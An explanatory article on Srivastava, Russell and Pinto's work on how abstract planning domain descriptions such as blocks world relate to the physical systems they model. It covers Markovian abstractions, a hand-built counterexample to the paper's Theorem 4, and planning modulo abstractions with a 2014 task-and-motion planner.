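# Srivastava, Russell and Pinto on What Planning Models Say About the World

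## What is a planning domain description, and what did the paper ask about it?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out a course of action in advance. A planner is a program that takes a model of some system, a starting situation and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The planning domain description is the part of this input that stays the same from one problem to the next. It specifies the kinds of fact the planner tracks and the actions that change them. Researchers have written domain descriptions for lifts, parcel delivery, robot arms and many puzzles.

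In *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* (2016), Srivastava, Russell and Pinto asked how these descriptions relate to the systems they represent. Their writers leave out nearly all the detail of the real system, and the paper's main finding is that leaving detail out of a correct model can make it incorrect. At the time, Siddharth Srivastava and Alessandro Pinto worked at the United Technologies Research Center, an industrial laboratory in Berkeley, and Stuart Russell worked at the University of California, Berkeley.

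### States, actions and plans

Most planning domain descriptions use a language similar to the input format of STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built in 1971. People kept using the format after they stopped using the planner. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, followed in 1998 as a common notation for a planning competition.

In these languages a state is a finite set of facts. Each fact applies a predicate, which is a property or relation, to particular objects: ontable(A) means that block A is on the table. Any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action *a* consists of three sets of facts: its conditions pre(*a*), the facts it adds, add(*a*), and the facts it deletes, del(*a*). Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, define the result of applying *a* in a state *S* as

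(*S* ∪ add(*a*)) ∖ del(*a*), if pre(*a*) ⊆ *S*,

and leave it undefined otherwise. Facts outside the two lists keep their truth value. A particular problem supplies the objects, an initial state and a set of goal facts. A plan is then a sequence of actions, each applicable when its turn comes, whose final state contains every goal fact.

The standard teaching example is blocks world, in which a robot hand stacks blocks on a table. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, print a version with five predicates and four actions. Its action for picking a block *x* up from the table comes to this:

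| pick-up(*x*) | |
|---|---|
| Conditions | clear(*x*), ontable(*x*), handempty |
| Adds | holding(*x*) |
| Deletes | clear(*x*), ontable(*x*), handempty |

Here clear(*x*) means no block sits on *x*. Suppose blocks A and B stand side by side on the table, the hand is empty, and the goal is on(A, B). All three conditions of pick-up(A) hold, and applying it leaves the state {ontable(B), clear(B), holding(A)}. The action stack(A, B) requires holding(A) and clear(B), deletes both, and adds on(A, B), clear(A) and handempty. Applying it achieves the goal, so pick-up(A) followed by stack(A, B) is a plan.

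Some STRIPS-like languages also allow conditional effects, which are changes that an action makes only if a stated condition, called the premise, holds when the action is applied. Srivastava and colleagues use conditional effects in their examples.

### Why the descriptions are so short

Srivastava and colleagues describe a physical pickup as a sequence of arm and gripper movements. Control inputs to the motors implement each movement, and a pattern of voltages implements each input. Planners depend on descriptions that leave out these details, as the table above does.

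One gain is compactness, since the same five predicates and four actions serve for any number of blocks. Even so, ten blocks give 131 possible facts (100 for which block is on which, ten each for ontable, clear and holding, and one for the hand), and each additional predicate at least doubles the number of conceivable states. Recording joint angles and block positions to the millimetre would make any search unmanageable.

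The uniform format also makes planning faster. Even the simplest form of planning is PSPACE-complete, and no efficient general method is known for problems in that class. Planners therefore use heuristics, which are quick estimates of how far a state is from the goal, and they can compute these from the domain description without human advice. Hoffmann and Nebel drop every delete list, so that a fact stays true once it becomes true. Their planner, FF, finds a solution to this easier problem in polynomial time and uses the number of actions in it as the estimate. For the two-block problem the estimate is two, which is correct. FF outperformed every other fully automatic system at the 2000 planning competition.

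An estimate of distance from the goal can only be as informative as the domain description it is based on. If two blocks differ in a way that no predicate describes, their estimated distances are the same, however different the two jobs would be for a robot.

### The block that the arm cannot reach

The paper's central example uses the standard description, in which an empty hand can pick up any block on the table that has nothing on top of it. Block A is at the back of the table with block B directly in front of it, and the robot reaches in from the front. Nothing sits on A, so clear(A) is true and pick-up(A) is applicable. The planner returns a plan whose first step is to pick up A, and the arm runs into B. Moving B aside first would have worked, but the description gives a planner no reason to do so.

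The missing condition cannot be stated briefly in the vocabulary of blocks world. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the set of blocks in the way depends on several continuous quantities: the position of the robot's base, the position and angle of the target block, the shapes of the arm and the block, the gripper's grasp, and the arm's path. Putting a block down raises a similar problem, since the block may then obstruct others. The standard pick-up action takes only the block as an argument, so it cannot specify a grasp or a path.

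Srivastava, Russell and Pinto concede that the standard description would be valid, but only if the robot were infinitely tall or hung from an infinitely high ceiling, and had a suction or magnetic gripper. Presumably, these requirements ensure that an arm coming straight down never has to pass between neighbouring blocks, that no tower is too high for it, and that the gripper can hold a block by its top face without needing room for fingers at the sides. They conclude that "one could argue" that planning research using STRIPS-like languages has never addressed the true blocks-world problem.

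The claim holds within the standard languages, where the usual description omits a condition on which success in the physical task depends, but it is too broad if read as a claim about planning research as a whole. *Planning with State Constraints and its Application to Combined Task and Motion Planning* (2015) presents a planner whose richer language encodes the sizes and positions of objects, with constraints that forbid any two of them, the robot included, from overlapping. Roboticists had also worked for years on making symbolic plans executable, and Srivastava and colleagues cite them. Nor does the omission matter for every use of the benchmark. Hoffmann and Nebel used blocks world as one of eight domains for developing a search algorithm, and for that purpose it makes no difference whether a real arm could carry out the plans. Still, the omission persists in the plain-English gloss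 of the 2026 version by Oswald and colleagues, who describe a block with nothing stacked on it as for that reason "accessible to be picked up by the robot arm".

An earlier version of the paper, from 2015, makes the same point with an imagined example in which a PR2, a two-armed research robot, empties a dishwasher. The model records each dish's position on a three-dimensional grid and allows for noisy cameras and unreliable movement. The best policy for this model may still make the robot reach for a plate when a spatula blocks every way of grasping it. Perfect sensors and motors would not help, because the grid omits details that determine whether the robot can grasp a dish.

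The authors considered treating the missing detail as chance, so that a pickup sometimes fails, and gave two objections. First, someone would have to work out every possible result, which means reasoning with the detail the model was meant to avoid. Second, the list of results would be absurdly long, because with the arm's path and speed left out, each movement might scatter any collection of broken crockery across the kitchen. A modeller could ignore the remote cases and keep a rough failure rate as a practical compromise, but a planner could not work out from that rate alone that the spatula has to move first.

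### Metaphysics, in a limited sense

McDermott, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wrote in *PDDL*, the language's manual, that PDDL should express the "physics" of a domain, meaning its predicates, the possible actions and their effects. Srivastava and colleagues use the same figure of speech, though without citing the manual. They compare writing a domain's rules to doing physics, and the real-world scenario to the universe that the physics is about. Studying how the rules relate to that universe requires an assumption about what the universe is like, and this assumption is the "metaphysics" in the paper's title.

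Srivastava, Russell and Pinto assume a universe that a STRIPS-like language can describe exactly and in full detail. Its actions are deterministic, so each has a single result in each state. The authors start from the exact description, remove predicates or action arguments from it, and ask whether the shorter description is still correct.

The negative results are stronger because the paper assumes that a perfect description of the world exists, written in the same language as the shortened version. If the paper had started from a real robot, a defender of the standard languages could have blamed any failure on continuous motion, noisy sensors, and other details that nobody expected a list of facts to capture. In the assumed universe, the only thing that happens to the perfect description is that someone shortens it, so any error in the result comes from the shortening.

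The assumption also limits the positive results. When the authors prove that a way of shortening a description is safe, the proof covers only systems that have an exact description of this kind. A robot arm moving through continuous space is not obviously such a system, so blocks world with a real arm motivates the theorems but isn't clearly an instance of them. A physical workshop is a harder case than the assumed universe, so it is reasonable to expect a method that fails in the assumed universe to fail in the workshop too, but showing that a safe method remains safe there requires a separate argument.

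Srivastava and colleagues list three ways in which simplifying a solvable real-world problem can go wrong:

- The simplified model may be unsolvable, with no plan for a goal that the real system can reach.
- Its plans may be incorrect, so that they fail when a robot executes them, as with the block at the back of the table.
- The simplified system may behave in a way that no STRIPS-like description can express.

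The paper uses a formal test to check whether a shortened description still predicts the real system correctly. The test compares simplifying after each action with simplifying once at the end. One remedy for descriptions that fail is a richer notation that can express angelic nondeterminism, in which the agent itself can choose the outcome.

### Two neighbouring problems

Planning researchers had long known that domain descriptions contain mistakes. In *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models*, Nguyen and Kambhampati (2014) assume that experts will forget things, and let them mark conditions and effects that an action might have beyond those listed. Each way of deciding which of these the action really has gives one candidate model. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018) gives a small example with two possible conditions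 and three possible effects, which makes 2⁵ = 32 candidates. Nguyen and Kambhampati look for plans that succeed in many of the candidates, and prove that even measuring how widely a given plan succeeds is #P-complete, as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

In that setting, the correct model is one of the candidates and uses the same language and predicates as the others. Srivastava and colleagues call their problem orthogonal to this one. If a blocks-world description omits the requirement that the hand be empty, adding handempty repairs it, but if the description omits the arm's path, no choice among the five existing predicates will repair it.

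Recent work on machine-written descriptions shows how easily the two get mixed up. Oswald and colleagues had three language models write domain descriptions from English text and scored each result against a hand-written reference. The score is the average of the share of the reference's plans that work in the new description and the share of the new description's plans that work in the reference. For blocks world, the best average was about 80 percent, and some single runs reached 100. This is a sensible test for ordinary mistakes, but a description that scores 100 agrees with the standard one on every plan compared, and the standard one still permits the robot to reach for A through B.

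The other neighbouring question is which problems belong to a domain. Grundke, Röger and Helmert (2024) observe in *Formal Representations of Classical Planning Domains* that nothing in a PDDL domain description rules out a starting state in which block A rests on B and B rests on A. They propose adding logical rules that define the legal problems. One rule defines "above" by following "on" downwards through any number of blocks, and another makes any state in which a block is above itself illegal. With a small extension, their rules can express every property of a starting state that a computer can check in polynomial time. The rules restrict starting states but don't change the actions. A starting state with A behind B satisfies all their blocks-world rules, and pick-up(A) is still applicable in it.

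### The two versions of the paper

The version with the dishwasher appeared in the papers of the 2015 AAAI Fall Symposium on sequential decision making for intelligent agents. Srivastava and colleagues wrote it for researchers who work with probabilities and rewards. In the abstract they warn only of incorrect solutions, although they also mention unsolvable models in the conclusion. This version already had the title but not the passage explaining "metaphysics". They published the better-known version at the main AAAI conference in Phoenix, Arizona, in February 2016. That version uses blocks world instead of the dishwasher, and its abstract lists all three failures.

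Neither version reports an experiment. The 2016 paper consists of nine definitions, five theorems with supporting lemmas, some worked examples, and an outline of a planning method. To show that the method is practicable, the authors point to existing robot planners, including one by Srivastava and Russell. The theorems need no experiments, but the authors also write that the failures affect "a large class of solvable real-world problems" and that there is "some evidence" the failures have held planning technology back in practice. They base both claims on the blocks-world argument and on the effort roboticists had spent making symbolic plans executable. They did not survey existing domain descriptions to count how many go wrong.

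## When does an abstract model predict the real system correctly?

Srivastava and colleagues test an abstract model by comparing two ways of predicting the result of a sequence of actions. One removes the detail after every action, as a planner with only the abstract model must. The other keeps the detail until the end and removes it once. The model passes if both give the same predictions for every sequence of actions and every starting point.

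### The Markovian condition

Let *X* be the set of concrete states, meaning the states of the full model. An abstraction is a function *f* that assigns an abstract state to each of them. In most of the paper *f* simply deletes a predicate, so two concrete states get the same abstract state when they differ only in facts about that predicate. The set of concrete states behind an abstract state *s* is

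γ(*s*) = {*x* ∈ *X* : *f*(*x*) = *s*}.

For any set *C* of concrete states, [*C*] is the set of abstract states that *f* assigns to its members. An action *a* of the full model takes each concrete state to exactly one concrete state. Its abstract version is

[*a*](*s*) = [{*a*(*c*) : *c* ∈ γ(*s*)}].

[*a*](*s*) is the set of abstract states found by applying *a* to every concrete state that *s* represents and abstracting each result. The set can have several members even though *a* is deterministic, because *a* may take two of those concrete states to states with different abstractions. Applying [*a*] to a set of abstract states gives the union of the results for its members.

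The abstraction is Markovian if, for every abstract state *s* and every sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ in that order,

[*a*₁ … *a*ₖ](*s*) = [*a*ₖ](… [*a*₁](*s*) …).

The left side abstracts the whole sequence, and the right side chains the abstract actions. The name comes from probability theory, where a process is Markovian if its future depends only on its present state.

The right side always contains the left, because any concrete run that starts in a concrete state that *s* represents passes through a series of abstract states, and the chain allows each step in that series. The two sides therefore differ only when the chain predicts a result that no concrete run produces.

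Such extra results don't harm a heuristic, because they can only make the goal look closer than it is. Bäckström and Jonsson, in *Bridging the Gap Between Refinement and Heuristics in Abstraction* (2013), proved that distance estimates from an abstraction never exceed the true distance if every concrete step has a matching abstract step that costs no more. They also showed that this implies little about plans, with an example in which the estimates are never too high and the abstract states form a two-step path, but the concrete system has no transitions.

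### Dropping in_gripper

The paper's running example has a gripper that approaches blocks from the left or the right. The pickup action puts block *b* in the gripper if the gripper is empty. The place action has a conditional effect that moves *b* from the gripper to the chosen location if in_gripper(*b*) holds. Suppose an abstraction drops only in_gripper. Let *s* be an abstract state in which *b* is at location *l*₁ and the gripper is empty, and consider pickup at *l*₁ followed by place at *l*₂.

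Every concrete state behind *s* has an empty gripper. In each of them pickup puts *b* in the gripper, and place then puts it at *l*₂. The sequence as a whole has a single abstract result:

[pickup, place](*s*) = {*b* at *l*₂}.

Now chain the abstract actions. [pickup](*s*) is an abstract state *s*′ with no fact about what the gripper holds. Some of the concrete states behind *s*′ have *b* in the gripper and others do not, so place has two possible results:

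[place]([pickup](*s*)) = {*b* at *l*₂, *b* not moved}.

Every run that begins with this pickup moves *b*. But a planner cannot rule out *b* staying where it was, because the abstract state does not record that the pickup has just happened. Since the planner must allow for both results, it can never guarantee that a plan will move a block.

The example relies on a gap in the printed model, in which pickup deletes neither empty(gripper) nor the block's old location. If pickup deleted both, and we counted only physically possible states, *b* would be in the gripper exactly when it had no location. The abstract state after pickup would then still show whether the gripper held *b*, so dropping in_gripper would be harmless. Srivastava, Russell and Pinto stipulate that their model is accurate, so the example stands, but the variation shows that dropping a predicate is harmless when the remaining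 ones determine its value.

Srivastava's later position paper, *Safe Goal-Directed Autonomy and the Need for Sound Abstractions* (2018), applies the same reasoning to blocks world. Whether an arm can reach a block depends on earlier place actions, which may have put something in the way, but the standard predicates do not record this. An accurate abstraction with these predicates is therefore non-Markovian. The usual planning languages can express only Markovian models, so a description of the domain written with these predicates in one of those languages is incorrect.

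### Abstractions that pass

The paper identifies a class of abstractions, called forall-exists, that always pass the test. An abstraction belongs to this class if, for every *s*′ in [*a*](*s*), the action *a* can take every concrete state behind *s* to some concrete state behind *s*′. The definition allows concrete actions to have several possible results, but the paper assumes they have only one. For any concrete state *c* behind *s*, the result *a*(*c*) then lies behind just one abstract state. The definition requires it to lie behind every member of [*a*](*s*), so [*a*](*s*) has exactly one member. Concrete states that share an abstract state before an action therefore also share one after it.

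The authors' paraphrase of the definition is too weak because it requires only that the predicted states overlap with the states actually reached, which is true of every abstraction.

Theorem 1 states that forall-exists abstractions are simulation relations, which Robin Milner introduced in 1971 for comparing programs. One system simulates another if it can match each of the other's moves and remain matched afterwards. Here the concrete system simulates the abstract one because every concrete state behind *s* can produce any result the abstract model lists. The abstract system also simulates the concrete one, which is true of any abstraction by the definition of [*a*]. A forall-exists abstraction therefore gives matching in both directions, which is called a bisimulation.

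According to Theorem 2, every forall-exists abstraction is Markovian. Each abstract step in a series that the chain predicts has a matching concrete step from whatever state the run has reached. Each series therefore has a concrete run that follows it throughout, so the chain predicts no results that the concrete system cannot produce.

Bäckström and Jonsson study a looser version of this property, in which a concrete run may take several actions for each abstract step. It guarantees that from every concrete state that *s* represents, a planner can reach at least one concrete state represented by any abstract state that is reachable in the model. The weaker properties they consider guarantee a route only from some state that *s* represents, which may not be the one the system is in.

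Theorem 3 gives a way to recognise some forall-exists abstractions from the domain description alone. An abstraction is precondition-preserving if it keeps every predicate that appears in an action's preconditions. All the concrete states that map to the same abstract state then satisfy the same preconditions, and each action makes the same additions and deletions in all of them, so the resulting states also map to the same abstract state.

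This argument works only if "preconditions" includes the premises of conditional effects. In the gripper example, the only condition containing in_gripper is a premise. If premises did not count, dropping in_gripper would be precondition-preserving, and Theorem 3 would contradict the example.

The theorem is correct when premises are included, but it then permits dropping very few predicates. None of the six predicates in the gripper example can be dropped, because each appears in some premise. The same is true of standard blocks world, where each of the five predicates is a condition of some action. The theorem does permit dropping a predicate that actions change but never depend on, such as a record of which blocks the robot has touched.

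A deletion can be safe without being precondition-preserving. The predicate `free`, for example, records whether a side of a block is unobstructed. It appears in premises of `pickup`, so dropping it is not precondition-preserving. But those premises affect only changes to `free` itself, so none of the remaining predicates depend on it. Each abstract action therefore has a single result, and the abstraction is Markovian. A broader rule would allow any deletion that leaves the behaviour of the remaining predicates independent of what was deleted. Srivastava later wrote that the conditions for a Markovian result "appear to be rare", but gave no count of real domain descriptions to support this.

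### Testing Theorem 4

Srivastava and colleagues also looked for an exact sign that an abstraction is non-Markovian. Suppose the abstract model lists *s*₂ as a possible result of doing *a* in *s*₁. The non-Markovian residue is the set of concrete states behind *s*₁ from which *a* does not lead to *s*₂:

{*c* ∈ γ(*s*₁) : *a*(*c*) ∉ γ(*s*₂)}, when this set is not empty.

In the gripper example, let *s*₁ be the abstract state after pickup, *a* the place action, and *s*₂ the result in which *b* has not moved. The residue is the set of states with *b* in the gripper. A residue by itself means only that an abstract action has more than one result. The abstract model becomes wrong when earlier actions lead into the residue. Here, every run is in the residue after pickup, but the model still lists *s*₂ as possible.

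In the 2015 version, Srivastava and colleagues call a residue reachable if some sequence of actions takes all the concrete states behind some abstract state into the residue. They state in Lemma 2 that an abstraction with a reachable residue is non-Markovian, which is correct for the reason just given. In the 2016 version, they add Theorem 4, where they assert that an abstraction is non-Markovian if and only if it has a reachable residue.

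With the 2015 definition, the converse is false. The counterexample below does not come from the literature, but it is small enough to check by hand. Abstract state P has two concrete states behind it, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and Q has *q*₁ and *q*₂. The abstract states R, T, U and Z have one each: *r*, *t*, *u* and *z*. There are two actions:

| From | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *q*₁ | *q*₂ | *r* | *t*, *u*, *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
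| *a* leads to | *q*₁ | *r* | *z* | *z* | *z* | *z* |
| *b* leads to | *z* | *z* | *t* | *u* | *t* | *z* |

Doing *a* from P leads to *q*₁ or *r*, and *b* takes both to *t*, so the sequence as a whole gives {T}. In the chain, [*a*](P) = {Q, R}. Because Q also represents *q*₂, [*b*](Q) = {T, U}. The chain therefore predicts {T, U} instead of {T}, so the abstraction is non-Markovian.

Only *a* in P and *b* in Q have more than one abstract result, so the residues are {*p*₁}, {*p*₂}, {*q*₁} and {*q*₂}. None of them contains all of P or all of Q. No action leads to *p*₁, *p*₂ or *q*₂. Only doing *a* in *p*₁ leads to *q*₁, but *p*₂ belongs to the same abstract state as *p*₁, and *a* takes *p*₂ to *r*. Therefore, no residue is reachable.

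The error comes from Lemma 3, which is meant to prove the converse. Its proof takes the shortest sequence that fails the Markovian test and shows that some of the resulting concrete states behind a single abstract state lie in a residue, but the definition of reachability requires all of them to. In the counterexample, *q*₁ lies in the residue but *r* does not.

The theorem still fails if the definition is relaxed to fit the lemma. Changing one entry in the table, so that *b* takes *r* to *u*, gives a counterexample. After *a*, the only state behind Q is still *q*₁, which still lies in a residue, so the relaxed condition holds. But the whole sequence now produces both T and U, as the chain predicts, and no other sequence produces a disagreement, so the abstraction is Markovian. It is not forall-exists, since [*a*](P) has two members, so the converse of Theorem 2 is also false.

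A repaired condition has to consider everything the earlier actions produce. An abstraction is non-Markovian if and only if there are an abstract state *s*, a sequence α, an action *a* and an abstract state *s*₂ such that

*s*₂ ∈ [*a*]([α](*s*)) but *s*₂ ∉ [α *a*](*s*).

That is, the abstract model predicts *s*₂ from some abstract state that α really leads to, but *a* does not lead to *s*₂ from any concrete state that α produces. If this happens, the chain contains an extra result. Conversely, in the shortest sequence whose chain contains an extra result, the chain is exact for all the actions before the last one, *a*. The extra result must therefore arise at *a*, as the condition describes.

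Theorem 4 fails even when *f* only drops a single predicate. The counterexample takes this form if we give each of *r*, *t*, *u* and *z* a twin that behaves identically, and *f* drops the predicate that distinguishes the two states in each pair. Nothing later in the paper relies on the theorem, but anyone who checked an abstraction by searching for reachable residues could accept one that gives wrong predictions.

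### Sound and complete abstractions

Even a correct test for the Markovian condition would not guarantee that a plan works. The condition concerns sets of results, and a Markovian abstraction may list two results when only one is available from the system's actual state. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) gives a criterion that applies to plans directly. It describes the system at two levels in the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about how actions change the world. Each description is a theory that states what is true at the start, when each action is possible, and how each changeable fact depends on the last action. A theory may leave facts open, so that several possible worlds fit it.

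A refinement mapping translates each high-level action into a program of low-level actions and each high-level fact into a low-level formula. In the paper's example, an agent takes a shipment from a warehouse to a café. The high-level action of delivering stands for unloading the shipment and then getting a signature, and taking a route stands for driving along two roads in turn. The high-level fact that a shipment has priority means that it is express or the weather is bad.

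A high-level world matches a low-level one if there is a bisimulation between them. This means that they agree on every high-level fact at the start, a high-level action is possible exactly when its low-level program can run, and the two worlds still match afterwards. The high-level theory is a sound abstraction if every world that fits the low-level theory matches some world that fits the high-level theory. It is a complete abstraction if every world that fits the high-level theory matches some world that fits the low-level theory. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* uses these definitions, and *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) adopts them.

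If a sound high-level theory proves that a sequence of actions is executable and achieves a goal, the low-level theory proves that some way of carrying out the sequence achieves it. The planner can also refine the actions one at a time without backtracking, because any successful way of carrying out one action leaves the rest of the plan achievable. This typically shrinks the search space by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the plan. However, if the low-level theory leaves some facts open, the right low-level steps may differ from one possible world to another, and the agent may not know which world it is in.

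A complete high-level theory proves that a high-level sequence achieves a goal whenever the low-level theory proves that some way of carrying out the sequence achieves it, so the planner does not miss any such sequence. The delivery theory is sound but incomplete. It leaves open whether the shipment has priority, so it allows that the agent might take route A and then route B. The low-level theory rules this out because it includes the fact that the shipment is express, and express shipments may not use the road that route B requires. Adding the priority and a full list of routes to the high-level theory makes it complete as well as sound.

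Soundness is stricter than the Markovian condition in that all ways of carrying out a high-level action must have the same effect on the high-level facts. This excludes the altered counterexample above, in which *a* has two results. Soundness is more lenient in that predictions only have to be right in situations the agent can reach from the start by carrying out high-level actions.

Banihashemi and colleagues prove that an abstract model is sound if and only if the low-level theory meets two conditions. It must imply the translated starting facts. It must also imply that, after any sequence of high-level actions, the translated preconditions hold exactly when the corresponding programs can run, and the high-level facts change as predicted. Standard blocks world fails the precondition requirement for a physical arm, as in the example of the block at the back of the table.

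The same framework can help construct an abstraction from only the low-level theory and the mapping. In *Agent Abstraction via Forgetting in the Situation Calculus* (2020), Luo, Liu and colleagues use forgetting, a logical operation that removes symbols from a theory while keeping what it implies about the rest. According to Banihashemi and colleagues, this yields a sound and complete abstraction if the possibility and effects of each high-level action depend only on the current high-level facts. Luo and colleagues also call that condition Markovian, though it is closer to the forall-exists property than to the equation that Srivastava, Russell and Pinto use. When the condition holds and the theory is built from a fixed list of true-or-false facts, a computer can always construct the abstraction.

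## How can a planner use a model that leaves details out?

Few useful deletions seem to pass the Markovian test, so Srivastava and colleagues also propose a way to plan with abstractions that fail it. Their notation lets a shortened description be imprecise without being incorrect, and a more detailed solver checks each abstract plan.

### Two simple rewriting rules

The easiest way to drop a predicate *p* from a domain description is to edit each action. The authors give two rules:

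- T-ND1 applies when an effect *e* depends on *p* through a precondition or a premise. It replaces *e* with ND{*e*; ∅}, meaning that *e* may or may not happen.
- T-ND2 applies when *e* itself changes *p*. It removes *p* from *e* and keeps the other changes.

ND stands for demonic nondeterminism, which means that several outcomes are possible and the agent cannot choose among them, so a plan must work for all of them. The rewritten action allows every result the real action can have, but it may also allow others.

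In the paper's running example, the place action takes a block *b*, a location *l* and a direction of approach *d*. Two conditional effects determine where the gripper ends up:

equals(*d*, left) → gripper_at(left, *l*)
equals(*d*, right) → gripper_at(right, *l*)

Dropping equals and applying T-ND1 turns them into

ND{gripper_at(left, *l*); ∅}, ND{gripper_at(right, *l*); ∅}.

Each effect may now happen or not, so there are four possible outcomes, including one in which neither happens. Suppose the goal is to have *b* at *l* with the gripper on the left. No other action adds a gripper_at fact, so no plan can guarantee the goal, even if it branches on what the robot observes. In the real system, the robot can achieve the goal just by calling place with *d* = left.

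Deleting the fact equals(left, left) loses no information about the system's state, because the fact is true in every state. The error comes from T-ND1, which treats a value that the agent sets as an unknown fact about the world.

### Choices that belong to the agent

The model needs angelic nondeterminism here, which leaves the choice of outcome to the agent. Russell and two co-authors proposed the idea in 2007 in hierarchical planning, for high-level actions that an agent can carry out in more than one way. The result of such an action is open until the agent decides how to carry it out, but the agent will choose in its own interest.

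The rule T-Angelic combines both kinds of nondeterminism. Let *E* be the effects of an action, *S* the set of concrete states the system might be in, and Σ the set of all ways to assign objects to the variables of *p*. The rule replaces *E* with

AngelicND{ ND{ *E*[σ, *p*]ₛ : *s* ∈ *S* } : σ ∈ Σ }.

*E*[σ, *p*]ₛ is what remains of *E* after filling in the objects from σ and replacing *p* in each premise with its truth value in *s*. The agent makes the outer choice, over σ, when it sets the action's arguments. The inner choice, over *s*, depends on facts that the abstract state leaves out, so the agent does not control it.

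In the example, σ sets *d* to left or right. The value of equals is the same in every state, so each inner set has one member, and the rule gives

AngelicND{gripper_at(left, *l*); gripper_at(right, *l*)}.

A planner can now count on getting the gripper to the left. The argument *d* no longer has any effect in the description, so a modeller can remove it too. However, someone will have to choose a direction before a robot can act.

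Theorem 5 generalises the example. If the truth of *p* does not vary across the states in *S*, T-Angelic introduces only angelic nondeterminism. Srivastava, Russell and Pinto point out that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that their formula misses some cases in which the agent is in control. Suppose a box has two latches, exactly one of which is unlocked, and pulling that one opens the box. An abstraction drops the predicate that records which latch is unlocked. An agent that knows this detail can always open the box. But the formula fixes the agent's choice before the state, and for each latch there is a state in which pulling it leaves the box shut. The abstract model therefore gives the agent a choice between two actions, each of which might fail.

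### Effects that the abstract model cannot work out

Geometry creates a harder problem. In a more realistic version of the example, the robot can pick up a block only if no other block obstructs it from the direction of approach. Placing a block *b* adds the fact obstructs(*b*, *b*₂, *d*) for every block *b*₂ that *b* now obstructs from direction *d*. Whether *b* obstructs *b*₂ depends on the predicate shape_obstructs, which takes both blocks, their locations and the orientation of *b*.

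To write the resulting choices with T-Angelic, someone must first compute shape_obstructs for every combination of these arguments. In *Combined Task and Motion Planning Through an Extensible Planner-Independent Interface Layer*, Srivastava, Fang and colleagues (2014) estimated that a flat world with ten sample points along each axis, five objects and only grid-aligned paths would need close to 50,000 obstruction facts for the starting state alone. A similar grid for the base and one arm of a PR2 robot would need about 10¹¹.

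The formula, taken literally, is also wrong here. It gives the agent control over all the variables of *p*, but *b*₂ is not an argument of the place action. *b*₂ ranges over all the other blocks, and the robot cannot choose to affect only one of them with its placement. T-Angelic and Theorem 5 therefore need the condition that the agent sets every variable of the dropped predicate.

Demonic nondeterminism is no better. If every placement might obstruct anything, the blocks might end up obstructing one another in a circle, and no plan is safe. Srivastava and colleagues instead mark the effect as undetermined, meaning that reality fixes it but the abstract model cannot compute it:

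place(*b*, *l*): in_gripper(*b*), open(*l*) → at(*b*, *l*), ¬in_gripper(*b*), ¬open(*l*), +{obstructs}.

The last item means that the action may add some `obstructs` facts. Everything not marked this way is certain, so the description is correct but imprecise. However, a planner can't use the description alone to predict whether the next pickup will succeed.

### Planning modulo abstractions

To fill this gap, Srivastava, Russell and Pinto adapt SAT modulo theories (SMT), a method from automated reasoning. It handles logical formulas that contain statements from another field, such as arithmetic. A SAT solver first treats each arithmetic statement as a plain true-or-false variable. Suppose it proposes that *x* < *y* and *y* < *x* are both true. A second solver, built for arithmetic, rejects the proposal and returns a lemma, a new formula that rules it out. The SAT solver adds the lemma and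 searches again, until the arithmetic solver accepts a proposal or none remain.

Planning modulo abstractions works the same way:

1. An abstract planner finds a plan without considering the dropped details.
2. A detailed solver looks for values of the dropped arguments, such as grasps and paths, that make every step executable.
3. If it finds them, the problem is solved.
4. If not, it returns the reason as a fact in the abstract vocabulary, and the planner searches again.

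Formally, an abstract plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ stands for the claim

∃*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ : φ₀ ∧ *a*₁(*o*₁, *y*₁) ∧ φ₁ ∧ … ∧ *a*ₙ(*o*ₙ, *y*ₙ) ∧ φ_goal,

where the *o*ᵢ are the arguments that the planner chose, the *y*ᵢ are the dropped ones, and the φᵢ describe the states along the way. The detailed solver tests this claim.

Only in the 2015 version do Srivastava and colleagues list the practical difficulties, with a suggestion for each:

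| Difficulty | Suggestion |
|---|---|
| The detailed solver may be only probabilistically complete: it finds an existing solution with a probability that approaches one as it runs longer, but may never establish that there is none | Search in stages, with more computation at each stage |
| The dropped predicates have too many possible combinations of truth values | Assume optimistically that the necessary conditions hold |
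| Choosing values for the dropped arguments may require heuristics | Search in stages, as above |
| A planner that is not a SAT solver may have no easy way to take in lemmas | Run a separate search, with its own revised model, for each choice of values |

They conjecture, without proving it, that the whole procedure is probabilistically complete if the detailed solver is and if random sampling has a non-zero chance of finding workable values for every feasible plan. In the 2016 version they drop the list and the conjecture, and write that there is "ample evidence for the viability of this paradigm". The evidence is three earlier lines of work, including the 2014 robot system.

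### The 2014 robot system

Srivastava, Fang and colleagues built a layer of software between an ordinary task planner, such as FF, and an ordinary motion planner, which computes the robot's movements. The task planner works with pose references instead of coordinates. These are symbols such as gp_b1, which stands for "a grasping pose for b1".

The symbols are justified because the rule "for every pose *c*, if *c* meets the conditions, the robot can grasp b1" is equivalent to "if some pose meets the conditions, the robot can grasp b1". A symbol can then stand for that pose before anyone knows its coordinates. Srivastava, Russell and Pinto note that one could call this an angelic interpretation, because the planner assumes that a suitable value exists and leaves the interface to look for it. The number of symbols grows with the number of objects, regardless of how many poses the interface later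 samples.

In their small example, a gripper must move block b1 into a region S, but block b2 is in the way. The task planner starts with no obstructions in its model, so it plans to pick up b1 and place it in S. The interface samples grasping poses and calls the motion planner to find a path to each. When every attempt fails, the interface picks one of the poses, checks which objects the arm would hit in reaching it, and adds the fact that b2 obstructs b1. The task planner then produces a plan that moves b2 first. If a failure occurs later in a plan, the interface keeps the movements that worked and replans from there.

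These facts are weaker than the lemmas in SMT, which follow logically from the theory. "b2 obstructs b1" holds only for the pose and path that the interface tried, and another grasp might have avoided b2. The system therefore deletes everything it has learned after a set number of failures and samples new poses. It also did not use the mark for undetermined effects. Its put-down action lists no obstructions, so the description is incorrect by the standards of the 2016 paper. The system still produces executable plans because it checks every movement before accepting a plan.

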